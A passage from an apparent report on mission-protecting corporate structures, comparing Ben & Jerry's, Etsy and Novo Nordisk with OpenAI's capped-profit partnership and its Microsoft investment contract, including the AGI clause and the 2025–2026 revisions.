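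Ben & Jerry's still campaigns, but different people now decide how far the campaigning goes. The company told Food Processing (*While Ben Cohen Continues To Fight, Ben & Jerry's Shows its New Social Activism*, 2026) that it had recently campaigned on immigration enforcement and voting rights and had criticised the Trump administration. Mint's *Ben & Jerry's founders explore deal to separate ice cream brand from Magnum* reports that in October 2026 the founders were exploring a sale of the brand to an employee-ownership plan. The sale would need Magnum's approval, and Magnum says the brand is not for sale.

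### Etsy and the certification it let go

Etsy had no contract of this kind. It had been a certified B Corp since 2012 and kept the certification when it listed on the Nasdaq on 16 April 2015. The Race to the Bottom's *The Curious Case of Etsy* pointed out that the company was still an ordinary Delaware corporation, so its directors had the traditional duties. Its listing documents warned investors that losing the certification could harm its reputation, Entrepreneur reported.

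B Lab required certified Delaware companies to become benefit corporations within four years of the state's benefit corporation law taking effect or two years of their first certification, whichever came later (quoted in Posner, 2015). Etsy's deadline was the end of 2017. B Lab said the requirement was meant to help a company's mission survive new managers, investors and owners.

Etsy got new investors and new managers before the deadline. One investment firm suggested selling Etsy, and in May 2017 two others, TPG and Dragoneer, disclosed stakes of 4.3% and 3.7% and pressed for changes. Etsy replaced its chief executive and cut 230 jobs, 22% of its staff, according to Market Realist's *Etsy in 2017* (2018). In November it announced that it would not convert and would therefore lose its certification. It said this was because conversion is "a complicated, and untested process for existing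 public companies", as quoted in EcommerceBytes' *Etsy Gives Up B Corp Status to Maintain Corporate Structure*.

The evidence that the investors were to blame is mixed. Etsy said that it had held this position publicly over the past year, so it may have taken the position before TPG and Dragoneer appeared. Gunther (2017), in *B Corporations, at a crossroads*, counted about 80 other certified Delaware companies facing the same choice, and quoted a defender of B Lab's rule who conceded that it was the biggest obstacle to the movement's growth. Conversion was also legally difficult, because the form was untested in court and the change still needed a two-thirds vote. A company whose investors were pressing for higher returns would have struggled to win that vote, so the legal and financial reasons probably overlapped.

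NextBillion's *Etsy made mistakes* (2017) argues that social responsibility was not one of the company's mistakes. That may be right, but certification gave nobody the power to stop Etsy from dropping the commitment.

### How Novo Nordisk's foundation keeps control

Novo Nordisk makes insulin and the weight-loss drug Wegovy. Anyone can buy its listed B shares, but a holding company wholly owned by the Novo Nordisk Foundation has all the A shares, which each carry ten times as many votes. At the end of 2024 the A shares made up about 24% of the capital but had about 76% of the votes. Including its B shares, the holding company had about 28% of the capital and 77% of the votes.

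Investors cannot buy control of the company because the foundation's articles forbid it to sell the A shares. A Danish public authority supervises foundations that own businesses and must approve changes to their articles. The OpenAI Foundation also holds a minority of the equity and has the power to appoint directors, although through a different legal arrangement.

The foundation's purpose is to give the Novo companies a stable basis and to support scientific, humanitarian and social causes, largely with the companies' profits. It has no duty to hold down the price of insulin. In October 2025, after Novo Nordisk had lost ground to its American rival Eli Lilly, the foundation pushed to replace more of the board, and sooner, than the directors proposed. The chair and six other directors announced they would leave, and in November the foundation's own chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, took over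 as chair of the board. The foundation used its control as intended, to make the company respond faster to commercial pressure.

### What research on foundation-owned companies finds

Foundations control many large companies in northern Europe. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Thomsen and Rose, 2004) compared companies listed in Copenhagen and found that those under foundation control performed no worse than others. Economists had reason to expect worse results, since nobody in charge of a foundation gets rich when the company does well.

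In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, Hansmann and Thomsen (2013) compared 113 foundation-owned Danish companies with one another over the years 2003 to 2008. Companies did better when the foundation's board was more distant from their managers and so judged the company much as an outside owner would. Distance helps a foundation see whether a company is profitable, but a board needs detailed knowledge of the work to judge whether an AI model is dangerous.

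Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and Kuhn (2018) found in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* that foundation-owned companies change owners and managers less often, borrow less and survive longer. Campaigners for this kind of ownership often say that it makes companies six times as likely to last forty years.

Comparisons like these have a selection problem, because founders generally give a foundation a company that has already succeeded. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 companies start up and 20 are still operating after twenty years. The founders of ten of those hand them to foundations. Every surviving company, whoever owns it, then has an even chance of lasting another twenty years. Five of the ten foundation-owned companies reach forty, or 50%. Of the other 90 companies, 80 of which failed in the first twenty years, five reach forty, or 5.6%. Foundation ownership appears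 to multiply the chance of survival by nine, although it had no effect in this example.

Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing companies of the same age, size and industry. But they cannot easily observe why a founder chose a foundation, and a founder willing to give a company away may already have run it more patiently than others would. The studies are fairly good evidence that foundation control does not ruin a business, but much weaker evidence that it makes companies last longer.

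### Differences in AI

AI companies need far more outside money than most of these firms ever did. Novo Nordisk and Ben & Jerry's could pay for their growth largely from sales, and foundation-owned companies tend to borrow little. When a company must keep raising billions, investors can ask for a change in the terms each time.

AI also develops faster than courts decide cases. By the time Castel ruled, Ben & Jerry's had a different chief executive, its independent directors were gone and its foundation was preparing to suspend operations. A court could in principle reinstate a director, but it could not recall a model whose weights are already public.

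The largest difference from AI companies is who gets hurt when the mission's guardians lose. Ben & Jerry's campaigned less freely after its guardians lost, but a similar loss at an AI company may harm people with no connection to it. None of these cases tested whether a mission lock can make a company hold back a profitable but dangerous product. Novo Nordisk comes closest to having such products, but drug regulators decide whether a medicine is safe enough before it is sold, so the company's foundation does not have to.

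### Who enforces, who amends and who pays

| | Ben & Jerry's | Etsy | Novo Nordisk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | Contract with the sole shareholder | Private certification | Foundation's high-vote shares |
| Who can enforce it | Directors, over board seats; no outsider, over the mission | B Lab, by withdrawing the label | The foundation, by voting; a public authority supervises it |
| Who can change it | The owner changed the eligibility rules alone; a court has yet to decide whether it could | The company, by not converting | The foundation, with the authority's approval |
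| Who pays for the mission | The owner | The company | All shareholders, including the foundation |

Ben & Jerry's directors had the owner's promise about how it would vote, and they had to go to court when it stopped cooperating. Novo Nordisk's foundation holds the votes itself, so it could replace a board within weeks without going to court. Founders who want lasting protection for a mission should therefore give its guardian voting shares and make sure the owner cannot rewrite the conditions for serving as guardian. A contract can still help if it names people outside the owner's control who may enforce every clause, including those about the mission.

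It is harder to settle who should pay for the mission. Unilever bore the cost of decisions by Ben & Jerry's board that it could not veto, which gave it a lasting reason to weaken the board. Novo Nordisk's foundation shares the cost of its decisions, so it has less reason to be reckless with other people's money, but also less reason to show restraint. In the invented example of the early release, where investors as a group expect to gain $5bn, a foundation with 28% of the shares would give up an expected $1.4bn by choosing delay.

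## OpenAI's capped-profit company, 2019 to 2025

OpenAI's founders wanted a nonprofit to control their organisation, much as a foundation controls Novo Nordisk. But Novo Nordisk supports itself by selling medicines, while OpenAI had almost nothing to sell and expected to need billions of dollars. In March 2019 the founders announced a "capped-profit" company, a partnership in which investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of their money and any returns above that would belong to the nonprofit.

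### The 2015 nonprofit

OpenAI began as a Delaware nonprofit in December 2015. Its goal was to advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (OpenAI, 2015). Its backers included Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, and Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator and is now OpenAI's chief executive. They pledged $1bn, of which OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the first few years.

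The law ties a nonprofit's assets to its purpose, so the wording of the purpose matters. *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) quotes a certificate of incorporation that commits OpenAI to research, develop and distribute AI technology for the public's benefit and to "seek to open source" it when applicable. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) quotes a different text, from an exhibit in the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. There, the purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and a promise to "distribute" replaces the promise to open-source. The Verge dates the exhibit to December 2015, but the wording matches OpenAI's later mission statement, so the text probably comes from an amendment.

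In June 2015 Altman proposed paying researchers partly in Y Combinator shares, so that their potential gains would be "uncorrelated to what they build". Musk objected in November that this would muddy the researchers' incentives, and suggested an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it.

### How far the donations went

Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman first planned to raise $100m. Musk urged them to announce $1bn "to avoid sounding hopeless" and offered to cover whatever others did not give, according to emails that OpenAI (2024) published after he sued. OpenAI says it received less than $45m from Musk and more than $90m from other donors. At the 2026 trial, Musk said he had given $38m between 2016 and 2020, TechCentral.ie reported.

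The nonprofit's tax filings, collected on ProPublica's *Openai Inc* page, are consistent with OpenAI's total. Contributions were $13.8m in 2016, $33.2m in 2017, $49.9m in 2018 and $33.6m in 2019, which together make up about 13% of the pledge. Non-salary spending, including computing, rose from $4.6m in 2016 to $38.4m in 2018. By 2018 the nonprofit was spending slightly more than it raised.

OpenAI needed more computing power. In June 2017 Ilya Sutskever, its research director, told Musk that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly. Researchers had recently learned to spread one experiment over hundreds of processors, and he thought this had made the smallest competitive cluster 10 to 100 times larger. A month later he asked to increase OpenAI's graphics processors, the chips that train AI models, from 600 to 5,000, and estimated that one of Google's labs had about 100,000.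 OpenAI (2024) reproduces both emails.

Donations could have paid for that request, which would have cost $12m to buy and $5m–6m to run for a year, but not for the spending Sutskever expected to follow. He wrote that hardware spending would have to grow exponentially each year and that building AGI might take just under $10bn of hardware. At the rate of 2018, the nonprofit's best year for donations, raising that much would have taken 200 years.

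The founders therefore discussed forming a for-profit company in 2017, and Musk wanted majority ownership and initial control of the board. In August he held back his usual quarterly gift of $5m. In September he registered a benefit corporation as the proposed new structure, eight years before OpenAI adopted that form. Brockman and Sutskever refused his terms because they did not want one person to have absolute control of AGI. Musk left the board in February 2018.

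OpenAI chose which emails to publish while defending itself in court, but Musk's own messages support its account of how much money it needed. In December 2018 he wrote that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately". But in one exhibit, a colleague of Musk's reported that Holden Karnofsky, a director with links to large donors, might offer more money if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. She named no sum, and it is very unlikely to have been in the billions.

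Other AI labs have stayed nonprofits by working on a smaller scale. Paul Allen, the Microsoft co-founder, set up the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in 2014, and it publishes its models and training data openly. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia committed $152m to one of its projects over five years, about $30m a year. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, launched LawZero in June 2025 with about $30m from donors to work on safer AI. OpenAI's nonprofit spent more than $30m in 2018 alone. Ai2 and LawZero show that a nonprofit can do useful AI research, but neither is trying to build the largest models, so they don't show that a nonprofit could have carried out OpenAI's plan.

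### The 2019 partnership

In a limited partnership, a general partner runs the business and limited partners share in the profits. OpenAI LP's general partner was a small company that the nonprofit wholly owned, so the nonprofit's board made the decisions. Investors and employees were limited partners and had no vote on who sat on that board. Lopatto and Field (2026), reporting from the trial for The Verge, describe documents in which the nonprofit contributed assets and received a limited partner's interest and a "residual interest". Most of the staff moved to the partnership. Fortune (2026) found that the nonprofit's spending fell from $51m in 2018 to $3.3m in 2019.

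OpenAI (2019) described the partnership's "primary fiduciary obligation" as advancing the aims of the OpenAI Charter, its 2018 statement of principles. All investors and employees signed agreements that put this obligation first, even if it cost them their whole stake. The paperwork opened with a warning that the partnership might never make a profit and had no duty to. The general partner could put all the cash back into research without owing the limited partners anything. OpenAI LLC, a later subsidiary, advised investors in its agreement to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

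These terms were stricter than Delaware's benefit corporation law, which leaves directors to decide how much weight the mission gets. The agreement for OpenAI LLC, as quoted by the campaign group Not For Private Gain, gives the duty to the mission "precedence over any obligation to generate a profit".

OpenAI also had rules for conflicts of interest on the nonprofit's board. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership at one time, and only directors without a stake could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including on payouts. In March 2019 the board had three employees (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever) and five outsiders. The charitable foundation of one outsider, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, was among the first investors.

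The nonprofit also kept control for tax reasons. Aprill and colleagues cite a federal appeals court that presumed a charity's work through a partnership furthers its charitable purpose if the charity keeps control. If the nonprofit had given up control, it would have lost that presumption and put its tax exemption at greater risk. The agreements gave the board a reason to refuse investors, but Aprill and colleagues warn that even the most careful structure is useless unless the directors do their duty.

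### Who would get paid, and in what order

The 2019 announcement gave the caps but not the order of payment. Fortune (2023) saw documents from the negotiations over Microsoft's investment that set out much of that order. Some early investors would get their original money back first. Most of the profit would then go to Microsoft until it had recovered its investment. After that, according to a Semafor report that Fortune (2023) relayed, Microsoft would take 49%, other investors 49% and the nonprofit 2%. Once investors reached their caps, the nonprofit would own the rest.

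Under these terms, which were not final, Microsoft could receive up to $92bn and the venture investors who were then buying employees' shares up to $150bn, or $242bn together. The financial columnist Matt Levine put the total of the old caps at about $272bn, according to Zvi in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*. The nonprofit would get little until OpenAI had paid out roughly that much, and almost everything afterwards.

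### The arithmetic of the cap

OpenAI capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment, so an investor who put in $10m could receive at most $1bn. If, hypothetically, that $10m bought 1% of the company and later fundraising did not dilute the share, the investor would reach the cap only when the company was worth $100bn.

A cap binds when the company is worth the cap multiple times what it was worth when the investor bought in. If the company later issues shares to others and the investor's 1% shrinks to 0.5%, the company must be worth twice as much before the cap binds. A much lower multiple can bind at about the same company value if the investor bought in at a higher valuation, as the last row shows.

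| Invented investment | Share | Cap | Most it can return | Company value at which the cap binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10m | 1% | 100 times | $1bn | $100bn |
| $10m, diluted later | 0.5% | 100 times | $1bn | $200bn |
| $1bn | 5% | 6 times | $6bn | $120bn |

OpenAI expected to set lower profit-cap multiples for later investors, and it negotiated them individually. A forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, quotes Altman as saying in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now", apparently for new investors. Given these individual negotiations, the post suggests describing OpenAI as a company that tends to negotiate profit caps with investors, rather than as a "capped-profit company".

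The Information and The Economist reported in 2023 that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025. The Decoder's *Microsoft to invest ten billion US dollars in OpenAI* (2023) repeated The Information's report, describing the rise as a planned change to the terms. According to the forum post, OpenAI never discussed or acknowledged the rise, and OpenAI has not published the contracts, so the rise is plausible but unconfirmed.

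If the reports are right, ten annual rises of 20% would increase a cap of 100 times the investment to 619 times, and the maximum return on $10m from $1bn to $6.2bn. Investors who had not reached their cap by 2025, and whose stakes then grew by 20% a year or less, would never reach it.

### The early release under a cap

In the hypothetical early-release example, investors without a cap have an expected gain of $5bn, which is the $10bn from releasing early minus a $5bn expected loss from the 1% chance of losing their $500bn company. The table also includes a nonprofit that owns everything above the investors' combined cap.

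| Combined cap on investors | Investors' expected result | Nonprofit's expected result | Investors prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1tn | +$10bn − $5bn = +$5bn | 0 | Release |
| $502bn | +$2bn − $5bn = −$3bn | +$8bn | Delay |
| $100bn | 0 − $1bn = −$1bn | +$10bn − $4bn = +$6bn | Delay |

A cap of $1tn has no effect, because investors would still receive the whole $10bn. They prefer delay only when the room left under the cap is less than $5bn, which is 1% of the company's value. When the company's value is far above the cap, they still prefer delay, but only slightly, because they have $1bn at stake on average.

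The cap does not remove the financial reason to release early, because the gain passes to the nonprofit, which expects to make $6bn in the last row. But the nonprofit's directors are not allowed to keep that money, and their legal duty to its mission requires them to consider the outsiders' expected loss of $50bn. A cap can therefore improve the decision only if the directors take that duty seriously.

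Real investors do not know how much the company will eventually be worth, so a cap affects their choices over a wider range of company values. Suppose the company can either accept a certain value of $100bn or gamble on even odds of $220bn or nothing. For the investor with 1% and a $1bn cap, the gamble would be worth $1.1bn on average without the cap, and the safe choice $1bn. With the cap, the gamble is worth only $500m, while the safe choice is still worth $1bn. If both values were a tenth as large, the cap would have no effect and the investor would prefer the gamble. A cap therefore discourages bets on enormous success, but not the ordinary risks of a company whose value is still far below the level at which the cap applies.

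### Why weaker incentives can be worth having

*Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) presents a theory of why a founder would accept limits on profit. It models a firm that sells something whose quality customers cannot prove in court, such as nursing home care. Once customers have paid, the founder can save money by lowering the quality, though doing so harms their reputation or troubles their conscience.

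The founder of a for-profit firm keeps every dollar saved by cutting quality. The founder of a nonprofit can spend it only on perks such as better offices or shorter hours, which are worth less than cash, say 50 cents on the dollar. Cutting quality also harms the founder's reputation and conscience. The for-profit founder therefore cuts quality until saving another dollar would do a dollar's worth of harm, while the nonprofit founder stops at 50 cents' worth. In the paper's notation, the for-profit founder chooses the quality *q* at which *c′(q) = b*, and the nonprofit founder chooses the higher quality at which *d·c′(q) = b*. Here *c′(q)* is the money saved by a small cut in quality, *b* is the harm to the founder from making that cut, and *d* is the value of a dollar of perks.

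Customers who foresee this will pay a nonprofit more. Staff will commit more of their careers to it and donors will give it more money, since nobody can take the proceeds for themselves. Even a selfish founder may therefore choose to set up a nonprofit. Later research fits the theory. Warren's *Nonprofits and The Power of Weak Incentives* cites studies in which nonprofit credit unions charged lower penalty fees than banks, and nonprofit hospitals offered more unprofitable services, such as emergency psychiatric care.

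OpenAI used its nonprofit form to recruit. Musk wrote that the "whole point" of the 2015 announcement was to attract talented people, and in his draft he admitted that the pay was low but defended "the goal and the structure". The nonprofit paid Sutskever $1.9m in 2016, so it did not rely on idealism alone. By 2019 OpenAI thought it needed "startup-like equity" to attract staff.

The cap on profits provided only part of the reassurance that nonprofit status gives. Nonprofit status weakens the incentive to make a profit on every dollar, while a cap leaves that incentive at full strength until the investor reaches the limit and then removes it. In 2019 investors were far from their limits, so staff and donors who wanted protection from the profit motive had to rely on the nonprofit's control of the company.

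Glaeser and Shleifer argue that nonprofit status reassures people only if the founder cannot collect their money, convert the firm and keep the profits. They thought US law made the founder's commitment not to do this fairly credible because it restricts, for example, what a converted hospital may do with its profits. OpenAI's donors had given about $97m by the end of 2018, before investors had any claim on the work. Once investors had a claim, the nonprofit's control and its right to profits above the caps protected those gifts.

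The model also predicts that donations will dwindle as a firm finds other income. Contributions to OpenAI's nonprofit fell to $2.7m in 2020 and $3,066 in 2021, though donors may instead have stopped giving because they noticed that the work had moved elsewhere. The model is less useful for explaining the harm in the early-release example, because it concerns people who deal with the firm. Strangers whom an AI model might harm benefit from weak incentives only if the people in charge already care about them.

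### Three objections to the cap

The cap was very high. When OpenAI announced it, TechCrunch noted that the cap would have no effect until a $10m investment had returned $1bn. *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (Feldman, Foulds and Pan, 2025) quotes an Observer article that found the cap so high that it "might as well not exist". *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing* (Irpan, 2020) compares the cap with what early investors earn from a very successful start-up.

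OpenAI replied that the multiple was "commensurate with the risks in front of us". With a cap of 100 times the investment, an investor who saw a 1% chance of reaching the cap, and otherwise expected nothing, would break even on average. At a 10% chance, the average return would be ten times the investment. Musk had told the founders that their chance was zero, so the early investors could reasonably have asked for a high multiple.

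The cap was in any case meant to matter only if OpenAI became extremely successful. Zvi quotes an estimate, based on the economist Anton Korinek's models of AGI, that puts OpenAI's value at $30.9tn. Investors with combined caps of $272bn would receive less than 1% of that, but 27% of a company worth $1tn. The value that OpenAI's *Our structure* gives for the nonprofit's stake implies that the company was worth about $500bn in October 2025. The first investors' caps may have been within reach by then, so the Observer's objection was stronger in 2019 than in 2025.

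The objection that the parties could renegotiate the cap has held up better. In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI said it might update the structure "as the world changes". Investors could ask for better terms, and a board that needed their money could agree. Such a change would reduce the nonprofit's distant claim on profits and hurt the public it was supposed to serve, which had no part in the negotiations and could not sue. The reported annual rise in the cap would be one example. In October 2025 OpenAI went further and replaced the capped interests with ordinary shares, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

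The cap limited how much investors could take out of the company, but not how large it could grow or how fast it could move. A fixed cap gives investors a reason to hurry. To an investor who discounts the future at 10% a year, $1bn in five years is worth $621m today, and $1bn in twenty years only $149m. A cap that rose by 20% a year would give investors close to it a reason to wait, because the extra payout would more than make up for the delay. Neither version of the cap set any condition for releasing a model, and that decision stayed with the nonprofit's board.

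## Microsoft's investment contract with OpenAI

Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor under the profit cap, committing about $13bn between 2019 and 2023. Its contract is the largest real test of writing a public mission into an investor's terms. The contract capped Microsoft's return, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology stopped at AGI. By the end of April 2026 the companies had agreed to remove both limits. They have never published the full contract, so most of what outsiders know comes from announcements, financial filings, press reports, and the evidence in Musk's lawsuit, in which Microsoft was a co-defendant.

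### The money and what it bought

Microsoft first supported OpenAI with computing time. In 2016 Altman negotiated what he called a $50m "compute donation" over three years, according to court exhibits that GeekWire, a technology news site, reviewed. In March 2018 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, heard that OpenAI planned a commercial arm. He asked colleagues whether its big donors knew, because he could not imagine they had funded an open research effort so that it could become a closed, for-profit one.

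Microsoft invested $1bn in OpenAI in July 2019, with an option on another $1bn. It also became OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier and received a commercial licence to its technology. In March 2021 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $2bn more, but it did not disclose this agreement until January 2023, when it announced a further $10bn.

Some of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI was computing credit. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that the 2019 deal began with about $1bn in cloud services, according to Blockport's *Nadella*. The companies have not published the split between cash and credit for the later rounds. Microsoft also paid gradually, and had funded $11.6bn of its $13bn commitment by September 2025, according to a filing quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter*.

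At the trial, Nadella described three ways Microsoft earned money from the deals (Piedmont Exedra, 2026). OpenAI paid for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. It also gave Microsoft a share of its earnings, which press reports put at 20% of revenue, though neither company has confirmed the figure. The third source was the return on the investment, the only one the profit cap limited.

In January 2023 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent the board a memo projecting a $92bn return on the company's $13bn investment, about seven times the money. According to GeekWire's report on the trial, a footnote in the memo showed the cap on that return rising 20% a year from 2025. After four such increases, the cap would have been $191bn. The footnote strongly supports earlier press reports that OpenAI's caps were due to rise.

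Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, predicted in 2019 that the cap would matter little. She wrote that it was larger than 90% of public companies and so not "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic", and that success would bring Microsoft far more through Azure. She has been right so far. OpenAI brought Microsoft $24.1bn of revenue in the year to June 2026 and $10bn in the following quarter, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). At the latest rate, the total would pass $92bn in less than two and a half years, although Microsoft has to pay for the data centres that generate this revenue.

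### A veto instead of a board seat

Microsoft never had a seat on OpenAI's board. Michael Wetter, who works on Microsoft's corporate deals, testified that it had "zero voting rights". But according to an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, Microsoft had approval rights over "Major Decisions", which included changes to OpenAI's structure, payouts to partners, mergers and dissolution. These decisions needed the consent of limited partners who had contributed a majority of the money. Microsoft's $1bn was 85% of the total, so the other partners could not outvote it.

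Microsoft also gained the right to place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI, and later one for every ten OpenAI employees. Nadella told the jury that these terms gave Microsoft broad access to the technology without operational control (Redmond Channel Partner, 2026). That is a fair account of daily business, since the nonprofit's board could release or withhold a model without asking Microsoft. However, the board could not change the company's legal form without Microsoft's consent.

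### The AGI clause

Under the 2019 agreement, OpenAI licensed only its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. This limit was meant to keep the most powerful systems, and the profits from selling them, from Microsoft, whose chief executive testified that his responsibility was to its shareholders. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI.

Accounts differ on how much Microsoft would have lost. Crouse (2025) wrote in *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* that Microsoft's existing licences and other commercial terms would end. GeekWire wrote that Microsoft would lose only access to future models, which fits the 2019 wording better. On that narrower reading, Microsoft could have kept selling older models, but customers would soon have wanted the newer ones.

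OpenAI's Charter doesn't specify how many kinds of work a system must do better than humans to count as AGI, or who measures this. OpenAI and Microsoft apparently tried to settle this in 2023. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a report by The Information, based on documents that OpenAI gave to investors. Under that year's agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems were able to generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. The documents put those profits at about $100bn.

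The reported test for AGI was the ability to earn $100bn in profit, though press summaries often shorten this to "AGI means $100bn in profit". OpenAI could therefore in principle have passed the test without having earned the money. This left room for argument, because someone would have had to forecast the profits. The board's power to decide is compatible with the profit test if the board's job was to judge whether OpenAI had met it.

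### Who stood to gain from a declaration

Declaring AGI would have shifted money from Microsoft to OpenAI without changing the technology. If OpenAI earned $100bn a year and paid Microsoft 20% of it until AGI (both numbers are invented), declaring AGI a year earlier would save OpenAI $20bn and cost Microsoft the same, before counting the value of the licence. OpenAI therefore had a reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had a reason to dispute the declaration. Fortune (2025) described the power to declare AGI as a possible way for OpenAI to end or change Microsoft's rights, and reported that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration. Windows Central relayed unconfirmed claims that OpenAI had considered declaring AGI on the basis of an AI coding agent.

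OpenAI also had reasons to delay declaring AGI, because it depended on Microsoft for computing and, until 2023, for its next round of funding, and a declaration would have started a dispute with its main supplier. The clause was meant to restrain commercial use after AGI, but it may have encouraged more of it beforehand, because Microsoft's licence would expire on an unknown date and the company had a reason to sell as much as it could before then.

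The profit test made the clause easier to apply. Few investors would commit $10bn if the other side could cancel their rights by announcing that a vague condition had been met. But profit was the wrong measure of a system's capabilities. A company could make $100bn in profit by selling many useful but unremarkable products, while a system that could do most human work might make none if OpenAI held it back as too dangerous.

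The clause was supposed to put humanity ahead of the investors, but the test also put the investors first. If the reports are right, Microsoft would have lost its rights only when OpenAI could pay its earliest investors the most they were owed. It is not clear whether the $100bn threshold would have risen along with the caps. If it had, the 20% annual increases would have raised it each year.

### The October 2025 terms

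OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to change its structure, and so to become a benefit corporation. A funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank also depended on OpenAI completing the conversion by the end of the year. Microsoft's adviser, Morgan Stanley, valued OpenAI at $122bn to $177bn, while OpenAI's adviser, Goldman Sachs, valued it at $353bn. A lower valuation would have supported a larger stake for Microsoft's $13bn investment.

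The agreement of 28 October 2025 removed the cap on Microsoft's return. OpenAI (2025) put Microsoft's stake at roughly 27%, worth about $135bn, or 32.5% before the recent funding rounds diluted it. On paper the stake was already worth more than the $92bn ceiling, even after adding one 20% increase, which would have brought it to $110bn. (The comparison is rough, because the ceiling limited payments over many years and the share price is an estimate of future profits.)

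OpenAI kept the right to declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Verification would affect Microsoft much less than before, because its licence to models and products would run through 2032 and cover models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails" that the announcement did not define. Verification would still end Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue. It would also end Microsoft's access to confidential research methods, which would otherwise expire in 2030. Microsoft would keep its rights to model weights, the numbers that make a trained model work, because the companies did not count them as research.

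In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, though OpenAI promised to buy another $250bn of Azure services. OpenAI could also develop products with other companies and release models with downloadable weights. Microsoft gained permission to pursue AGI on its own or with others.

The panel addressed the complaint that a party with a stake in the outcome would decide it. When OpenAI announced the panel, it did not name the members or say how they would be chosen, and the definition of AGI they were to apply remained private. The Decoder pointed out that Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" a few months before the companies made it the trigger for deals worth billions.

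### The 2026 revision

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced a partnership with Amazon, which planned to invest $50bn in OpenAI. Amazon would be the only outside cloud provider to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's system for managing teams of AI agents. The same day, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft jointly said that the terms between them had not changed, including the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it. Microsoft was considering legal action over the Amazon deal, according to a Financial Times report in The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026).

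The definition lasted another two months. On 27 April the companies announced that Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive, and that OpenAI could sell its products through any cloud provider, though they would normally appear on Azure first. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue from OpenAI's models, which The Decoder puts at 20%. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap. Microsoft (2026) described these payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

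Willison concluded from that phrase that the AGI clause no longer applied, and the Financial Times reported that the companies had scrapped it. None of the announced terms now depends on whether OpenAI has reached AGI, so the expert panel has no known role left under the contract. Microsoft is still losing access to OpenAI's frontier research, but for commercial reasons. OpenAI said it was winding down the transfer of everything except what Microsoft needs to sell its products.

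| | 2019 to 2023 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's return on its investment | Capped, with $92bn projected in 2023 | Uncapped, 27% stake | Uncapped, 24% stake by September |
| Licence | Exclusive, pre-AGI technology only | Exclusive until AGI, then non-exclusive to 2032 | Non-exclusive to 2032 |
| Cloud | Azure | Azure for developers' access to models, other clouds for some products | Any cloud, normally Azure first |
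| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | Reported as 20% | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, with a total cap |
| Who decides on AGI | OpenAI's board | OpenAI, with the panel's agreement | Nothing depends on it |

OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft are now capped at $38bn, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports* (2026). At a 20% share, OpenAI would reach the cap after $190bn of revenue. The cap will save OpenAI an estimated $97bn by 2030, according to AI Magazine's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn in New Deal*. The excess over the 2019 cap was to go to the nonprofit, but the excess over the new one stays in the company and benefits all its shareholders, including Microsoft.

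### What the contract protected

OpenAI never declared AGI, and Microsoft's return never reached its cap, so neither limit took effect. The AGI clause still gave OpenAI some bargaining power. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told the Financial Times that the company "gave up exclusivity in return for certainty" and no longer had to fear that OpenAI would trigger the clause. OpenAI thus traded a term meant to serve the public for the freedom to sell through Amazon and Google. The public benefits only indirectly, mainly through the OpenAI Foundation's shares, worth about $130bn in October 2025 (Taylor, 2025, *Built to benefit everyone*).

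Altman defended dropping the capped-profit structure by arguing that it suited a world with one dominant AGI effort, not many. The argument also works fairly well for dropping the AGI clause, because denying Microsoft access to OpenAI's systems protects nobody if several companies sell systems of similar ability. It is a weaker reason for not replacing the clause. The companies could have made Microsoft's access to the most capable models depend on published safety tests, but the closest the announced terms come to this is "appropriate safety guardrails".

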